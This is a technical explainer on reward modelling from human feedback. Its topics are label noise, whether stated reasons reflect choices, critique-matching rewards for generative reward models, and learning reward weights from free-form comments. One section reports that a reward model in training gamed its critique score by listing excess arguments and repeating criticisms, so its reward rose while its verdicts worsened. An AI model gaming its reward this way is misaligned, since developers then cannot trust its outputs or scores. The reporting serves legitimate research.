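In the experiment, reversing 16% of the labels halved the smaller model's average margin, while the larger model's halved at 33%. The margin should shrink somewhat, because noisy choices are weaker evidence. The harm comes from other patterns the model learns in place of the lost signal. With 30% of labels reversed, the correlation between a reply's length and its reward rose from 0.16 to 0.29.

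Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 replies to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. Picking with a clean model improved the score by 0.335, while picking with a model trained on 50% reversed labels was no better than choosing at random. The clean model had an advantage because the judge was trained on the same labels. The model trained on reversed labels still gave its picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew, which Wu finds worrying. This would happen with any model, because the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first 32.

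The effect of wrong labels also depends on which pairs are mislabeled. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly eliminated the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest margins left most of it intact. Wu connects this to choice blindness, which may be most common on close calls. However, annotators with no preference between two replies would choose at random and get only about half of the small-margin labels backwards, so reversing all of them is a harsher test than indifference.

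### When explaining changes the choice

In *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 students rated strawberry jams. Some first wrote down their reasons for liking or disliking each jam, while others wrote about something unrelated. According to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the ratings of students who gave reasons correlated at only 0.11 with experts' rankings, compared with 0.55 for the other group. Wilson and Schooler suggest that analysing reasons draws attention to the wrong criteria.

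Wilson and Schooler also had 243 students choose college courses. Rating every attribute of every course moved choices away from expert opinion too, and they say this kind of exercise can make people distinguish less between the options. Methods that ask for a judgement on each feature could have the same effect.

Agreement with experts is a questionable standard for taste, though. According to the MIT Press Reader, most of the students also tasted all five jams before explaining any of them, so they may have misremembered the flavours. In an early version, five people explained each jam immediately and agreed more closely with the experts, but that is too few people to show whether memory made the difference. A study of almost 400 people failed to replicate a related claim, that people make better complex decisions when distracted than when thinking.

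A better standard is whether people remain happy with their choice. In an experiment described in *Deliberation decreases the likelihood of expressing dominant responses*, people chose a poster for their home, and those told to deliberate were less satisfied with it a few weeks later. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) say that thinking about reasons is especially likely to change attitudes when people know little about the subject or when a contrary reason comes easily to mind.

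Explaining can also improve performance. *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?* (2011) combined 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. Thinking aloud alone had no measurable effect on task performance, but people who described or explained their thoughts did better than people who worked in silence. Recording the choice before asking for the reason should limit any effect, good or bad, but annotators who expect the question may still prepare for it.

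### Checks on real feedback

A real reason should help predict the same person's later choices. In the kettle example, the agent can offer a short reply without a list and a long reply with one. It estimates a 50% chance that the user will choose the short reply before the user names brevity as a reason, and 73% afterwards. If users who named brevity choose the short reply only half the time, their reasons don't help predict this choice. About 40 comparisons, each from a different user, would usually be enough to tell 73% from 50%.

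The test is worth repeating with other users' reasons. If those predict a person's choices as well as the person's own stated reasons do, the stated reasons probably reflect common ideas about good replies rather than that person's motives. The later comparisons should come days after the person explains their choices, because the Singapore study found that explaining a choice temporarily strengthens the preference for it.

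Prediction alone won't reveal an incomplete reason, but editing the replies can. Suppose an editor lengthens reply A to match B and changes nothing else. At β = 1, users who named brevity should then choose A this often:

| What users care about (weight) | Original A | Lengthened A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brevity (2) | 88% | 50% |
| Brevity (2) and lists (1.5) | 97% | 82% |
| Lists (2) | 88% | 88% |

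If the preference disappears, brevity was the whole reason; if it only weakens, brevity was part of the reason; and if it doesn't change, brevity wasn't the reason. The two versions should go to different people, as in the study of the novel, because someone who recognises a pair may repeat their answer to be consistent. It is hard to lengthen the reply without making it worse in other ways. If two editors read the same reason and change different things, the reason is too vague to train on.

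To test whether explaining a choice changes it, developers can show the same pairs to two randomly assigned groups and ask only one group for reasons. Using identical pairs would avoid a problem in Basu's pilot study, which couldn't separate the effect of the feature question from the effect of easier pairs. To reliably detect a drop from 60% to 50% in the share choosing A, each group needs about 390 independent answers. If the groups differ, either group's choices could be better, so developers should later ask both groups how satisfied they are with what they chose.

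## Using human critiques to train reward models that explain their verdicts

A *generative reward model* is a language model that reads a prompt and two replies, writes a critique comparing them, and then names the better reply. For the kettle question, it might write "A is short and its steps are in order, while B spreads them over several paragraphs" and then choose A. Writing the critique first lets the model work through the replies before it chooses, and developers can inspect the critique.

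*HelpSteer2-Preference* trained such a model to copy annotators' explanations, and its verdicts got worse. The usual method now is reinforcement learning, often with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several outputs for the same pair of replies, typically eight, each with its own critique and verdict. An output gets a reward of 1 if its verdict agrees with people's choice and 0 otherwise. GRPO then makes the outputs that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

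This procedure never checks the critique. If one output ranks reply A higher because it is brief and another does so because it has a bulleted list, both receive a reward of 1, even if the user cared only about brevity.

### Right verdicts with the wrong reasons

With only two possible verdicts, a guess is right half the time. If a model spots the real difference between the replies in 60% of pairs and guesses in the rest, it will be right 80% of the time, and a quarter of its right verdicts will be lucky guesses. Lucky answers are less common in mathematics, where a wrong argument seldom produces the right number.

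In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the problem on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which annotators explained their choices. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each model-written critique with the human one and classed the model's as flawed if the two shared too few main arguments. The last column below is calculated from the other two, assuming that every wrong verdict came with a flawed critique, which Wang and colleagues found to be almost always true.

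| Model | Accuracy | Right verdicts with a flawed critique | Implied accuracy when the critique is flawed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 26% | 54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80% | 34% | 58% |
| RM-R1 (7 billion parameters) | 65% | 44% | 45% |

When their critiques were flawed, these models did about as well as a coin toss.

The percentages in the third column appear to be shares of the correct verdicts. As shares of all outputs, they would be 21%, 27% and 29%, which may be why the paper also gives a range of 20–30%. The same mismatch between answer and reasoning was extremely rare on mathematics problems.

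In one of the paper's examples of a flawed critique, a model prefers an answer about the French Revolution for its better structure and calls both answers factually correct, but the annotator had rejected the other answer for historical errors. In other flawed critiques, the model's complaint is accurate but trivial.

Training on verdicts alone can worsen the reasons a model gives. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the share of reasons praising one reply without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, while the share of its correct verdicts that had unsound reasons rose from 40% to 47%.

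Unsound reasons matter even when the verdict is right, because a policy in training will produce replies unlike those in the test pairs. Lai and colleagues compared two generative reward models whose accuracies were within one percentage point of each other on three benchmarks. On HelpSteer3, the first model gave unsound reasons for 40% of its right verdicts and the second for 59%. The policy trained with the first model kept improving, while the one trained with the second got much worse even though its learned reward kept rising.

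The two reward models also differed in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the reasons. But across the reward models that Lai and colleagues used for training, the assistant's later performance had a correlation of only 0.37 with accuracy on HelpSteer3, compared with 0.95 for the share of pairs with both a right verdict and a sound reason. They had only about seven reward models, several built from the same base, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

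### What the HelpSteer3 critiques contain

All these studies use the critiques in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, which covers general requests, code, science and engineering, and several languages. The annotators' reasons are short, but they often contain several points, including faults in the preferred reply.

In one example, a user asks for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips, with the message that playing in advance relieves stress. The annotators preferred reply B. Their reasons come down to four points:

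- Reply A never names the product.
- Reply A uses hashtags, which don't suit advertisements.
- Reply A exceeds the character limit.
- Reply B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* compares these points with the reasons given by two OpenAI models, which both chose B. The larger model, o3, found three of the four points, while o3-mini found none. o3-mini praised B for its emoji and for labelling its advertisements "Under 100 Characters", but it didn't check their length.

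GPT-5 had split the annotators' free text into these points, dropping general remarks and repetitions. The researchers read 93 of the resulting lists and judged them faithful to the originals. They kept only examples with three to seven points, because shorter and longer lists often came from poor feedback.

### Paying a bonus for matching reasons

Wang and colleagues' method, RM-NLHF, adds a bonus to the reward when the model's critique resembles the human one. A separate language model, GPT-5-mini, does the scoring:

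1. It lists the core arguments in the human critique, meaning reasons strong enough to justify the verdict on their own. If the annotator found a fatal error, such as a serious factual mistake, only that error counts.
2. It lists the core arguments in the model's critique.
3. It matches the two lists. A match has to make the same point about the same reply, and each argument can be used once.
4. It calculates precision, the share of the model's arguments that match, and recall, the share of the human arguments that the model found. It combines them into F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

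Suppose the annotator gives two core arguments and the model gives three, two of which match. Precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. With only one match, F1 falls to 0.4. The reward is then

- −1 if the output has the wrong format
- 0 if the verdict is wrong
- 1 if the verdict is right but F1 is 0.5 or less
- 1 + λ if the verdict is right and F1 is above 0.5

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the size of the bonus. With λ = 0.5, here is how the bonus changes the training signal for a group of eight outputs:

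| Output | Number | Reward minus average, verdict only | Reward minus average, with bonus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right verdict, matching critique | 4 | +0.25 | +0.50 |
| Right verdict, other critique | 2 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Wrong verdict | 2 | −0.75 | −1.00 |

Training with the verdict-only reward reinforces the two badly argued outputs as much as the four good ones. Adding the bonus changes this, so that training neither reinforces nor discourages the two badly argued outputs.

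The model receives a bonus only when its verdict is correct, because a critique that leads to the wrong choice is rarely sound. When Wang and colleagues removed this condition, the model's accuracy fell slightly, and its critiques stopped improving late in training.

Because of the 0.5 cut-off, a model can identify the decisive error and still get no bonus. If the annotator named one fatal error and the model's critique includes it along with two other core arguments, precision is 1/3 and recall is 1, so F1 is exactly 0.5.

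### How the model gamed the score

Wang and colleagues first tried recall alone, which never falls when a critique gets longer. If the annotator made two arguments, a critique with ten arguments that include both has a recall of 1. The model learned to write too many points, and its benchmark results fell even as its training reward rose. F1 discourages this because it also takes precision into account. The ten-argument critique has a precision of 0.2 and an F1 of only 0.33.

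Using F1 didn't stop the model from gaming its critique score. Late in long training runs, it began repeating the same criticism, and its critique score rose while its verdicts got worse, an example of the over-optimisation described earlier. Wang and colleagues now instruct the scoring model to check for repetition first and give repetitive critiques a zero.

They chose the scoring method by testing several on 49 critiques that they had labelled by hand as sound or flawed. With the procedure above, GPT-5-mini agreed with 42 of the 49 labels. Without a human critique to compare them with, it agreed with only 24. With so few samples, 42 out of 49 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 73% to 93%.

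### Predicting the bonus where nobody wrote a critique

Most preference data has verdicts but no critiques. Giving the bonus only on pairs that have a critique worked worse than giving no bonus, possibly because the model is then rewarded for different things on the two sets of pairs.

RM-NLHF solves this with a second model, MetaRM. It takes the prompt, the replies and the generated critique, and predicts the reward the critique would have received if there had been a human critique to compare it with. Any prediction above 1 counts as a bonus, so an output with the right verdict receives 1.3 if MetaRM predicts 1.3. If the verdict is wrong, the output receives 0 whatever MetaRM predicts.

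MetaRM learns from the pairs with human critiques, and it has to keep learning because the reward model's critiques change during training. At every step, Wang and colleagues update MetaRM on fresh critiques before using its predictions. A version they froze at the start became steadily less accurate.

The training set had 164,062 pairs, 22% of which had human critiques. Across seven benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 63.4%, compared with 61.6% for the same model without the bonus. (The paper gives the first average as 64.8%, which doesn't match its seven individual scores.) The average gain of about two points is modest, but scores rose on every benchmark.

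### Stricter rewards

Under RM-NLHF, a right verdict still earns at least 1 however bad the critique is. Two other methods withhold the reward.

The method in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, which later work calls RC-GRPO, has the model list its reasons in order of importance. A scoring model matches them one to one with the annotator's points, so one sweeping reason can't count as several. If the verdict is wrong, the reward is zero. If it is right, the reward is the list's *average precision*, which is the sum of the precision at each matching reason divided by the number of human points. For example, if the annotator made two points and the model's first and third reasons match them, the score is (1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83, but if the second and third match, it is (1/2 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.58. This rewards the model for putting the important reasons first.

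This raised the share of human points that the model recovered on HelpSteer3 from 25% to 37%, while verdict-only training lowered it to 21%. On creative writing, which other annotators had judged, the share rose only from 24% to 25%. Verdict-only training lowered it to 17% there, so the main benefit was to keep the reasons from getting worse.

R-Align assigns a reward of 1 if the verdict is right and the critique identifies the decisive factors in a reference explanation, and 0 otherwise. Gemini 3 Pro writes the reference explanations. For HelpSteer3, it merges several annotators' reasons into one explanation. For data without critiques, it is told which reply people preferred and invents a justification for that choice after the fact.

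When a 14-billion-parameter reward model was trained with R-Align, 29% of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 had unsound reasons, compared with 47% under verdict-only training. An assistant trained with the R-Align reward model averaged 61.7% on eight benchmarks, compared with 59.4% for one trained with the verdict-only reward model.

### Turning critiques into keypoints

An overlap score can show that a critique fell short, but not which points it missed or got wrong. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies these points by turning critiques into *rubrics*, short lists of keypoints that a good critique of the two replies should cover. One model writes the rubric from the prompt and the replies. It is first trained on rubrics that a larger language model derived from human critiques. Another model, the verifier, marks each keypoint as matched, missing or incorrect in a given critique.

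For the kettle replies, the rubric and the verifier's marks might look like this:

| Keypoint | What the model's critique says | Mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A puts the steps in order | A's steps are in order | Matched |
| A doesn't say how long to leave the vinegar in | A omits the soaking time | Matched |
| B gives the time | B includes the soaking time | Matched |
| B gives it only in the third paragraph | B gives it in the opening line | Incorrect |
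| B is long | Nothing | Missing |

With m matched, u missing and e incorrect keypoints, precision is m / (m + e) and recall is m / (m + u + e). Their F1 simplifies to

score = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

Here the score is 6 / (6 + 1 + 2) = 0.667. If the critique had left out the position of the soaking time instead of getting it wrong, the score would have been 6 / 8 = 0.75, so an error lowers the score more than an omission does. EnGRICH multiplies the 0.667 by 0.5 and adds the result to the reward for a right verdict, for a total of 1.333.

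Unlike RM-NLHF's F1, this score doesn't count anything in the critique that the rubric doesn't cover, so a model could add irrelevant complaints without lowering its score. The model showed little sign of doing this, since its outputs were about as long as those of the other methods.

The marks also help when all eight outputs reach the wrong verdict. Every output then earns 0, so none beats the average and the model would learn nothing from the pair. EnGRICH picks one of the eight, shows the model the rubric and the marks but not the right answer, and asks for a revision. If the revision reaches the right verdict, it replaces the original. With the score above, the revision would earn 1.333 and the group's average would be 0.167, so the revision would beat the average and training could reinforce it.

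The rubric writer also keeps learning. It gets a higher reward when its rubric scores critiques with right verdicts above those with wrong ones. Where a human critique exists, the rubric should also rank critiques within each of these two groups in the same order as the human-derived rubric.

Li and colleagues trained on 12,000 pairs with human critiques and 48,000 without, and retrained the earlier methods for comparison. These are the average scores over seven benchmarks:

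| Training | Pairs used | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Verdict only | 60,000 | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| RC-GRPO | 12,000 | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| RM-NLHF | 60,000 | 66.2 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 60,000 | 69.2 | 70.3 |

EnGRICH beat verdict-only training on every benchmark with both models, by 1.3 to 6.4 points. RM-NLHF and RC-GRPO barely beat verdict-only training. RC-GRPO could use only a fifth of the data because it needs a human critique for every pair, but RM-NLHF did not have this limitation. The advantage RM-NLHF showed in its own paper may depend on the base model or on the longer training there.

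It is less clear how much of EnGRICH's gain comes from the human critiques. When Li and colleagues froze the rubric writer after its initial training on these critiques, the averages fell to 66.2 and 66.7, about the level of verdict-only training. So the gain depends on training the rubric writer further, and that training uses only verdicts for four fifths of the pairs. But accuracy and critique quality both rose as the number of human critiques increased from none to 12,000 with the same 60,000 pairs.

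They also used the reward models to train an assistant. Because a generative reward model only compares replies, the assistant wrote eight replies to each prompt and the reward model ranked them in a tournament. The winner earned 1, the last-placed reply earned 0 and the others were spaced evenly in between. The assistant's score on a test of following precise instructions rose from 84.8% to 87.1% after training with EnGRICH and fell slightly after training with each of the other three methods.

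### Does a matching critique mean a sound judgement?

Every figure for critique quality above depends on a language model that compares critiques with a reference critique, and changing either the model or the reference can change the result a lot. Among Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3, 26% had flawed critiques by Wang and colleagues' measure, but only 12% did by R-Align's.

The R-Align figure is probably biased in favor of Gemini models, because a newer Gemini model wrote the references and did the scoring. When that newer model was itself evaluated, it was largely agreeing with itself. It had the lowest rate of unsound reasons of any model tested, 5.6% on HelpSteer3. On another benchmark, it agreed with people's verdicts only 63% of the time, yet just 1.6% of its correct verdicts were counted as badly reasoned.

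Using a second scorer is a partial check. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* scored the same models with Qwen and with DeepSeek-R1 and got almost identical results (R² = 0.98). The ranking therefore doesn't depend on one scorer's quirks, but two language models can still make the same mistake.

Annotators sometimes invent their reasons, and a reward model trained to match invented reasons learns what people find plausible. Annotators can also miss real errors, and when the model's critique includes one they missed, RM-NLHF counts it as a false alarm.

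Lai and colleagues accept that a choice can have several good reasons but consider this a small problem in practice, since the strongest models nearly always agree with the reference. This agreement is weak evidence when a strong model also wrote the reference. Agreement with human references is much lower. Even after EnGRICH training, on pairs where the verdict was right, the F1 between the models' points and the annotators' was only 18–19%. Bad critiques must explain some of that gap, and legitimate differences about what to mention probably explain some too.

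The most convincing evidence comes from tasks where a program, rather than an annotator or another model, checks the result. Wang and colleagues had a language model write eight solutions to each of 164 programming problems and used reward models to pick one. Without any selection, a single solution passed all the tests 77% of the time. The verdict-only model's picks passed 75% of the time, and RM-NLHF's picks passed 86%. The gap was smaller on mathematics problems, at 67.6% against 66.0%. These results cover only replies that are objectively right or wrong. For tone and taste, the evidence still comes mainly from other language models' verdicts.

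A reward model's critique may have nothing to do with the verdict that follows it, even if the critique matches a perfect reference. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* reports that a model rewarded only for its reasons gave verdicts that contradicted them. Rewarding both the reasons and the verdict removes the contradiction, but the model could still base its verdict on one reason and write about another.

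Developers can check for this by editing the replies, as in the test described earlier for people's reasons. The test is easier to run on a model than on a person, because a person may remember the first version and try to be consistent.

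## Turning free-form comments into reward weights

Annotators write critiques when asked to compare two replies. A user who sees only one reply is more likely to say "Good job" or "I like short replies", which gives the agent no rejected reply to learn from. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) uses how pleased the person sounds as evidence about the reward weights of whatever the comment is about.

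Their procedure has five steps:

1. Split the message at punctuation marks, since people often make several points at once.
2. Score how positive or negative each piece sounds.
3. Classify the piece as evaluative, imperative or descriptive.
4. Use that classification to find the features it refers to.
5. Update the weights on those features.

### What a comment refers to

*Evaluative* feedback praises or criticises what the agent just did. *Imperative* feedback names something it should have done instead. *Descriptive* feedback says which features are good or bad. These types match the teacher's three options in Hillier and colleagues' arithmetic example.

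Each form needs its own kind of grounding. Here is how it would work for comments on reply A, the short one with the bulleted list:

| Comment | Form | Where the features come from | Short | List |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Good job" | Evaluative | The reply the agent gave | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| "One short paragraph would have been better" | Imperative | The reply the user describes | 1 | 0 |
| "I like short replies" | Descriptive | The words themselves | 1 | 0 |

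The last two columns make up a list f, which shows how much the comment refers to each feature. Sumers and colleagues scale each list to add up to 1, so that all three forms carry equal weight.

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls descriptive feedback a weakly defined term, but classifies it as feedback about features, whereas most other feedback is about particular behaviours. The agent can therefore use a description to learn something about replies it hasn't written yet.

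To sort comments into the three forms, Sumers and colleagues hand-labelled 685 remarks from pilot experiments and trained a simple classifier on their words and word pairs. The classifier's weighted F1 score was 0.86.

### Scoring the tone

The sentiment score comes from a rule-based program for social media posts, which Hutto and Gilbert introduced in *VADER*. The version in Hutto, Klein and colleagues' *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader* looks up a value for each emotional word, adjusts it for nearby words and adds up the results. "Very" strengthens the word after it, and "not" multiplies that word's value by −0.74. The program then converts the total x to a score between −1 and 1 using x / √(x² + 15), and Sumers and colleagues multiply the result by 30.

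In the comment "Not a good move", the word "good" scores 1.9, and "not" changes this to −1.41. The formula converts that to −0.34, which gives a sentiment of about −10. A comment whose word scores add up to 2.24 gets 0.5, which is a sentiment of 15.

### Updating the weights

The agent assumes that

ζ = f · w + noise

where ζ is the sentiment, w is the list of hidden weights and the noise follows a bell curve with mean zero and variance σ². Finding w from such measurements is linear regression. The Bayesian version keeps a mean μ for each weight and a table Σ, which holds the variance of each weight and the covariance of each pair. After a comment, the agent calculates

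k = Σf / (f · Σf + σ²)

new μ = μ + k · (ζ − f · μ)

new Σ = Σ − k(Σf)ᵀ

The bracketed term in the middle line is the gap between the sentiment the agent observed and what it expected. The list k determines how far each weight moves to close that gap. Weights the agent is unsure about move furthest.

In Sumers and colleagues' experimental game, objects were worth between −10 and 10. They gave every weight a prior with mean 0 and variance 25, which puts about 95% of the probability in that range. They set σ² to 0.5 because this value worked best in a search.

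Suppose the user says "Good job" about reply A, and the comment has a sentiment of 15. With f = (½, ½), both entries of Σf are 25 × ½ = 12.5, and f · Σf is also 12.5. Each entry of k is therefore 12.5 / 13 = 0.96, and each mean rises to 0.96 × 15 = 14.4. Each variance falls from 25 to 25 − 12.5² / 13 = 12.98, and the covariance becomes −12.02.

If the user instead says "I like short replies" with the same sentiment, f is (1, 0). The entry of k for brevity is 25 / 25.5 = 0.98, so the mean of the brevity weight rises to 14.7 and its variance falls to 0.49, while the mean and variance for lists stay the same.

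| | After "Good job" | After "I like short replies" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean weight on short | 14.4 | 14.7 |
| Mean weight on list | 14.4 | 0 |
| Variance of short | 12.98 | 0.49 |
| Variance of list | 12.98 | 25 |
| Correlation | −0.93 | 0 |

The strong negative correlation means that if brevity matters more than the agent thinks, lists must matter less. "Good job" leaves the same ambiguity as "A is better". To act, Sumers's learner draws one set of weights at random from its beliefs and picks the best behaviour under those weights. After "Good job", it would choose a short reply without a list over a long reply with a list half the time. After "I like short replies", it would do so 99.8% of the time.

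These weights are on a different scale from those in the comparison example, where brevity had a weight of 2 and β set the unit of reward. Here, the unit comes from multiplying the sentiment by 30. An agent that used 14.7 in the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1 would predict that this user almost never picks a long reply over a short one, and the comment doesn't support that prediction.

### Two quirks of the regression

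The user might well say both "Good job" and "I like short replies." Most people would take the second comment to explain the first and conclude that the list had little to do with the praise. But the regression gives lists a weight of 13.9, almost as high as the 15.0 it gives brevity.

This happens because f is scaled so that its entries add up to 1, so the agent treats praise as a statement about the average weight of reply A's features. If the average is 15 and brevity is worth 15, lists must be worth 15 too. Without the scaling, praise would describe the total, and the same two comments would give 14.7 for brevity and only 0.3 for lists. But then praise for a reply with many features would count for more than a description of one feature, which Sumers and colleagues wanted to avoid.

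The agent also becomes confident very quickly. A single description cuts the variance from 25 to 0.49, whatever the user says. If the user praises short replies on Monday and criticizes them equally strongly on Tuesday, the mean returns to 0 and the variance falls to 0.25. The agent is then nearly certain that brevity doesn't matter, when it should suspect that the answer depends on the question or that it misread one of the comments. Setting σ² too low carries the same risk as overestimating β.

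### What human teachers wrote

To collect natural comments, Sumers and colleagues recruited 208 people and paired them as teachers and learners. The learner steered a robot for eight seconds through a level with 20 coloured shapes, five in each corner, and had time to reach only one corner. An object's colour determined whether it was worth collecting, and its shape determined how much it was worth. Only the teacher could see the values. After each episode, the teacher could send any messages they liked.

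The 104 pairs played ten episodes each. Evaluative feedback appeared in 63% of episodes, descriptive feedback in 34% and imperative feedback in 6%. These figures are approximate because the classifier produced the counts, and they add up to more than 100% because some teachers used several forms at once. Imperative feedback was probably rare because it is much harder to describe the best route in words than to write that pink squares are good.

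Teachers mostly described features at first and switched to praise as the learners improved. When learners did badly on the sixth level, teachers went back to describing features. An agent that could learn only from praise and criticism would therefore miss most of the information in the early episodes, when it needs that information most.

The messages were also messy. Some teachers became frustrated when learners ignored them, and some misunderstood the task or wrote about other things. Sumers and colleagues kept these messages in the data.

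### Three artificial learners

The procedure described so far is the *literal* learner. It has trouble with comments that contain no emotional words, such as "pink circles" or "top left". Their sentiment is 0, which the regression treats as evidence that the features in question are worth nothing, rather than as missing data. That zero lowers the variance as much as praise would.

The *pragmatic* learner adds two rules about what people leave unsaid. If a comment sounds neutral, the learner assigns it a sentiment of 15, on the theory that people mention things worth having. After each update, it makes a second update with a sentiment of −30 for every feature the comment didn't mention. Sumers and colleagues chose these rules by hand, whereas formal models of implied meaning derive such inferences from assumptions about how speakers choose their words.

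The second rule harshly penalizes features that a comment doesn't mention. After "I like short replies", it would push the weight on lists from 0 to −29.4, so the agent would avoid lists twice as strongly as it sought brevity. Peng's method only treats an unmentioned feature as irrelevant. The second rule may suit a game in which a teacher who names one kind of object usually means that the others aren't worth the time, but it could do real damage in an assistant.

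The third learner is a small neural network with no list of colour words and no sentiment program. It turns each word into 30 numbers, averages them over the message, adds the feature counts of what the learner had just collected, and outputs a weight for each of nine features. It learned from 388 of the human episodes. Sumers and colleagues expanded this data by replaying each episode under all 36 possible reward functions, changing the words and objects to match. This kept the network from learning that pink is always good.

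They then recruited 148 new people as teachers and paired each with one of the three artificial learners. The scores are percentages of the highest possible score, averaged over ten levels. The replayed column shows how the same learners did with messages that teachers in the original experiment had written to human learners.

| Learner | Replayed messages | Live teacher | Live pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
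| Literal | 30.6 | 34.7 | 46 |
| Pragmatic | 38.2 | 42.8 | 47 |
| Neural network | 25.3 | 35.0 | 55 |
| Human | – | 44.3 | 104 |

The pragmatic learner scored an estimated 7.8 points higher than the literal one across both conditions, with a 95% interval from 2.7 to 12.9. The network tied with the literal learner in live play, even though it had no hand-written rules. The benefit of a live teacher grew over the episodes, presumably because live teachers could respond to their learner's mistakes.

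The pragmatic learner's score looks close to the human one, but the test conditions favored each side in different ways. Human learners saw their score after every episode, which can help a lot, and the artificial learners didn't. In a very similar game in *Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020), people who had no teacher and learned only from their scores averaged 59 points out of a possible 186, while people whose teacher could chat with them and see the same display averaged 100. The human learners in this comparison also had a disadvantage, because they had to steer the robot against the clock, while the artificial ones picked the best of the 124 possible sets of objects according to their current weights. The human pairs also came from a different recruitment site and included the learners who ignored their teachers. So the human score of 44.3 isn't a clean measure of human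 understanding or an upper limit on what an agent could learn from these comments.

### Which comments each learner could use

In another test, the learners received comments drawn at random from the whole collection, so each comment could come from a different teacher. After each comment, they played 100 new levels.

| Learner | All comments | Evaluative only | Descriptive only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
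| Literal | 40.5 | 38.7 | 40.6 |
| Pragmatic | 52.5 | 50.4 | 58.2 |
| Neural network | 47.6 | 54.3 | 53.2 |

The pragmatic rules helped most with descriptions, where they added nearly 18 points. Instructions alone were the least useful: the literal learner scored 16.7 and the pragmatic one 31.7. One likely reason is that all the instructions in this game pointed to a corner, and the learners credited everything in that corner, including objects the teacher would have told them to avoid.

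The network gained the most from the change of test, rising from 25.3 with replayed messages from one teacher at a time to 47.6 with a mixture. Sumers and colleagues suspect that it is vulnerable to people who express themselves unusually. One such person contributes only an occasional comment to a mixture, but an assistant in ordinary use serves one person for a long time, so a user whose style the network can't interpret would get poor results every time. This is a good reason not to judge such a model by its average over a pool of speakers.

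The network also misread negative descriptions, such as a remark that a certain colour is bad. Teachers seldom wrote these, because it is more useful to tell a learner what to collect, so the network had few examples to learn from and tended to treat any mention of a colour as a recommendation. Averaging the words probably made this worse, because it discards their order, so "take pink not yellow" and "take yellow not pink" have the same average. More data would help with rare patterns, as Sumers and colleagues suggest, but the network would still be unable to distinguish sentences that differ only in word order.

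### Comments outside the vocabulary

The literal and pragmatic learners use hand-written patterns to find features in comments, matching colour words like "pink" and "magenta" and corner phrases like "top left". This works because the researchers picked shapes and colours that are easy to name and knew in advance what teachers would talk about.

*Show or Tell?* demonstrated how easily that can change. Some teachers in that study saw only the objects' values, not their shapes and colours. Shape words made up 0.2% of these teachers' words, compared with 11.1% for teachers who saw everything, and colour words made up 1.7%, compared with 13.0%. They wrote about positions and numbers instead, as in "first one was -7, the others were small amounts 2,1,1". A vocabulary of shapes and colours would match nothing in that comment, and a sentiment program wouldn't classify −7 as criticism.

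A better vocabulary would only partly solve this. Human learners who got such messages averaged 59 points, the same as people with no teacher. When teachers with the same restricted view demonstrated good play instead of writing, they did as well as teachers who saw everything. If the user and the agent don't perceive the same features, the agent may learn more from watching the user than from reading what they write.

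The method fails in a different way on the comment "I'm reading this on my phone with one hand", which contains neither "short" nor "list" nor a synonym for either. If the classifier calls the comment descriptive, f is zero everywhere and the agent learns nothing. If the classifier calls it evaluative, the pragmatic learner treats the neutral tone as approval and raises the weights on every feature of the reply the user was struggling to read. Newer methods replace the patterns with a language model. Some also use what people say to specify features that the robot's reward function lacked, as in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026).

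### When tone is a poor guide to reward

Even with a perfect vocabulary, the regression assumes that people sound pleased in proportion to how much they value the features they mention. Customer feedback gives some idea of how often this assumption fails.

Potteiger (2026), in *What sentiment analysis can't see*, had GPT-5.4 label the tone of 70,450 conversations with a fundraising platform's support team. Customers had rated 3,911 of the conversations from 1 to 5, and tone correlated only 0.36 with those ratings. Of the conversations with a negative tone, 29% had a low rating, compared with 9% of all rated conversations. Low ratings were therefore more common when the tone was negative, but most conversations with a negative tone did not have one. Some customers stayed polite and then gave the lowest rating. One of them, who had asked for a refund of a duplicate charge, later described the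 experience as "A definite run around".

When the same model estimated the customer's satisfaction instead of their tone, the correlation rose to 0.47, and 51% of the conversations it flagged had low ratings. Potteiger works for the company whose platform did the labelling, and that company has an interest in this result. Still, the result suggests that the procedure could easily be changed to estimate how satisfied the person is with the behaviour instead of how they sound.

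Complaints are a less reliable sign of overall satisfaction than praise. *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (Loop, Bertram and colleagues, 2026) compared comments about SAP's business software with the satisfaction scores that the same people gave. Of those who wrote a positive comment, 92% were satisfied or very satisfied, but so were 22% of those who wrote a negative one. In a survey about tutorials, 47% of the people who wrote negative comments were very likely to recommend the tutorial. However, the comment box asked how to improve it, which invites criticism even from people who liked it.

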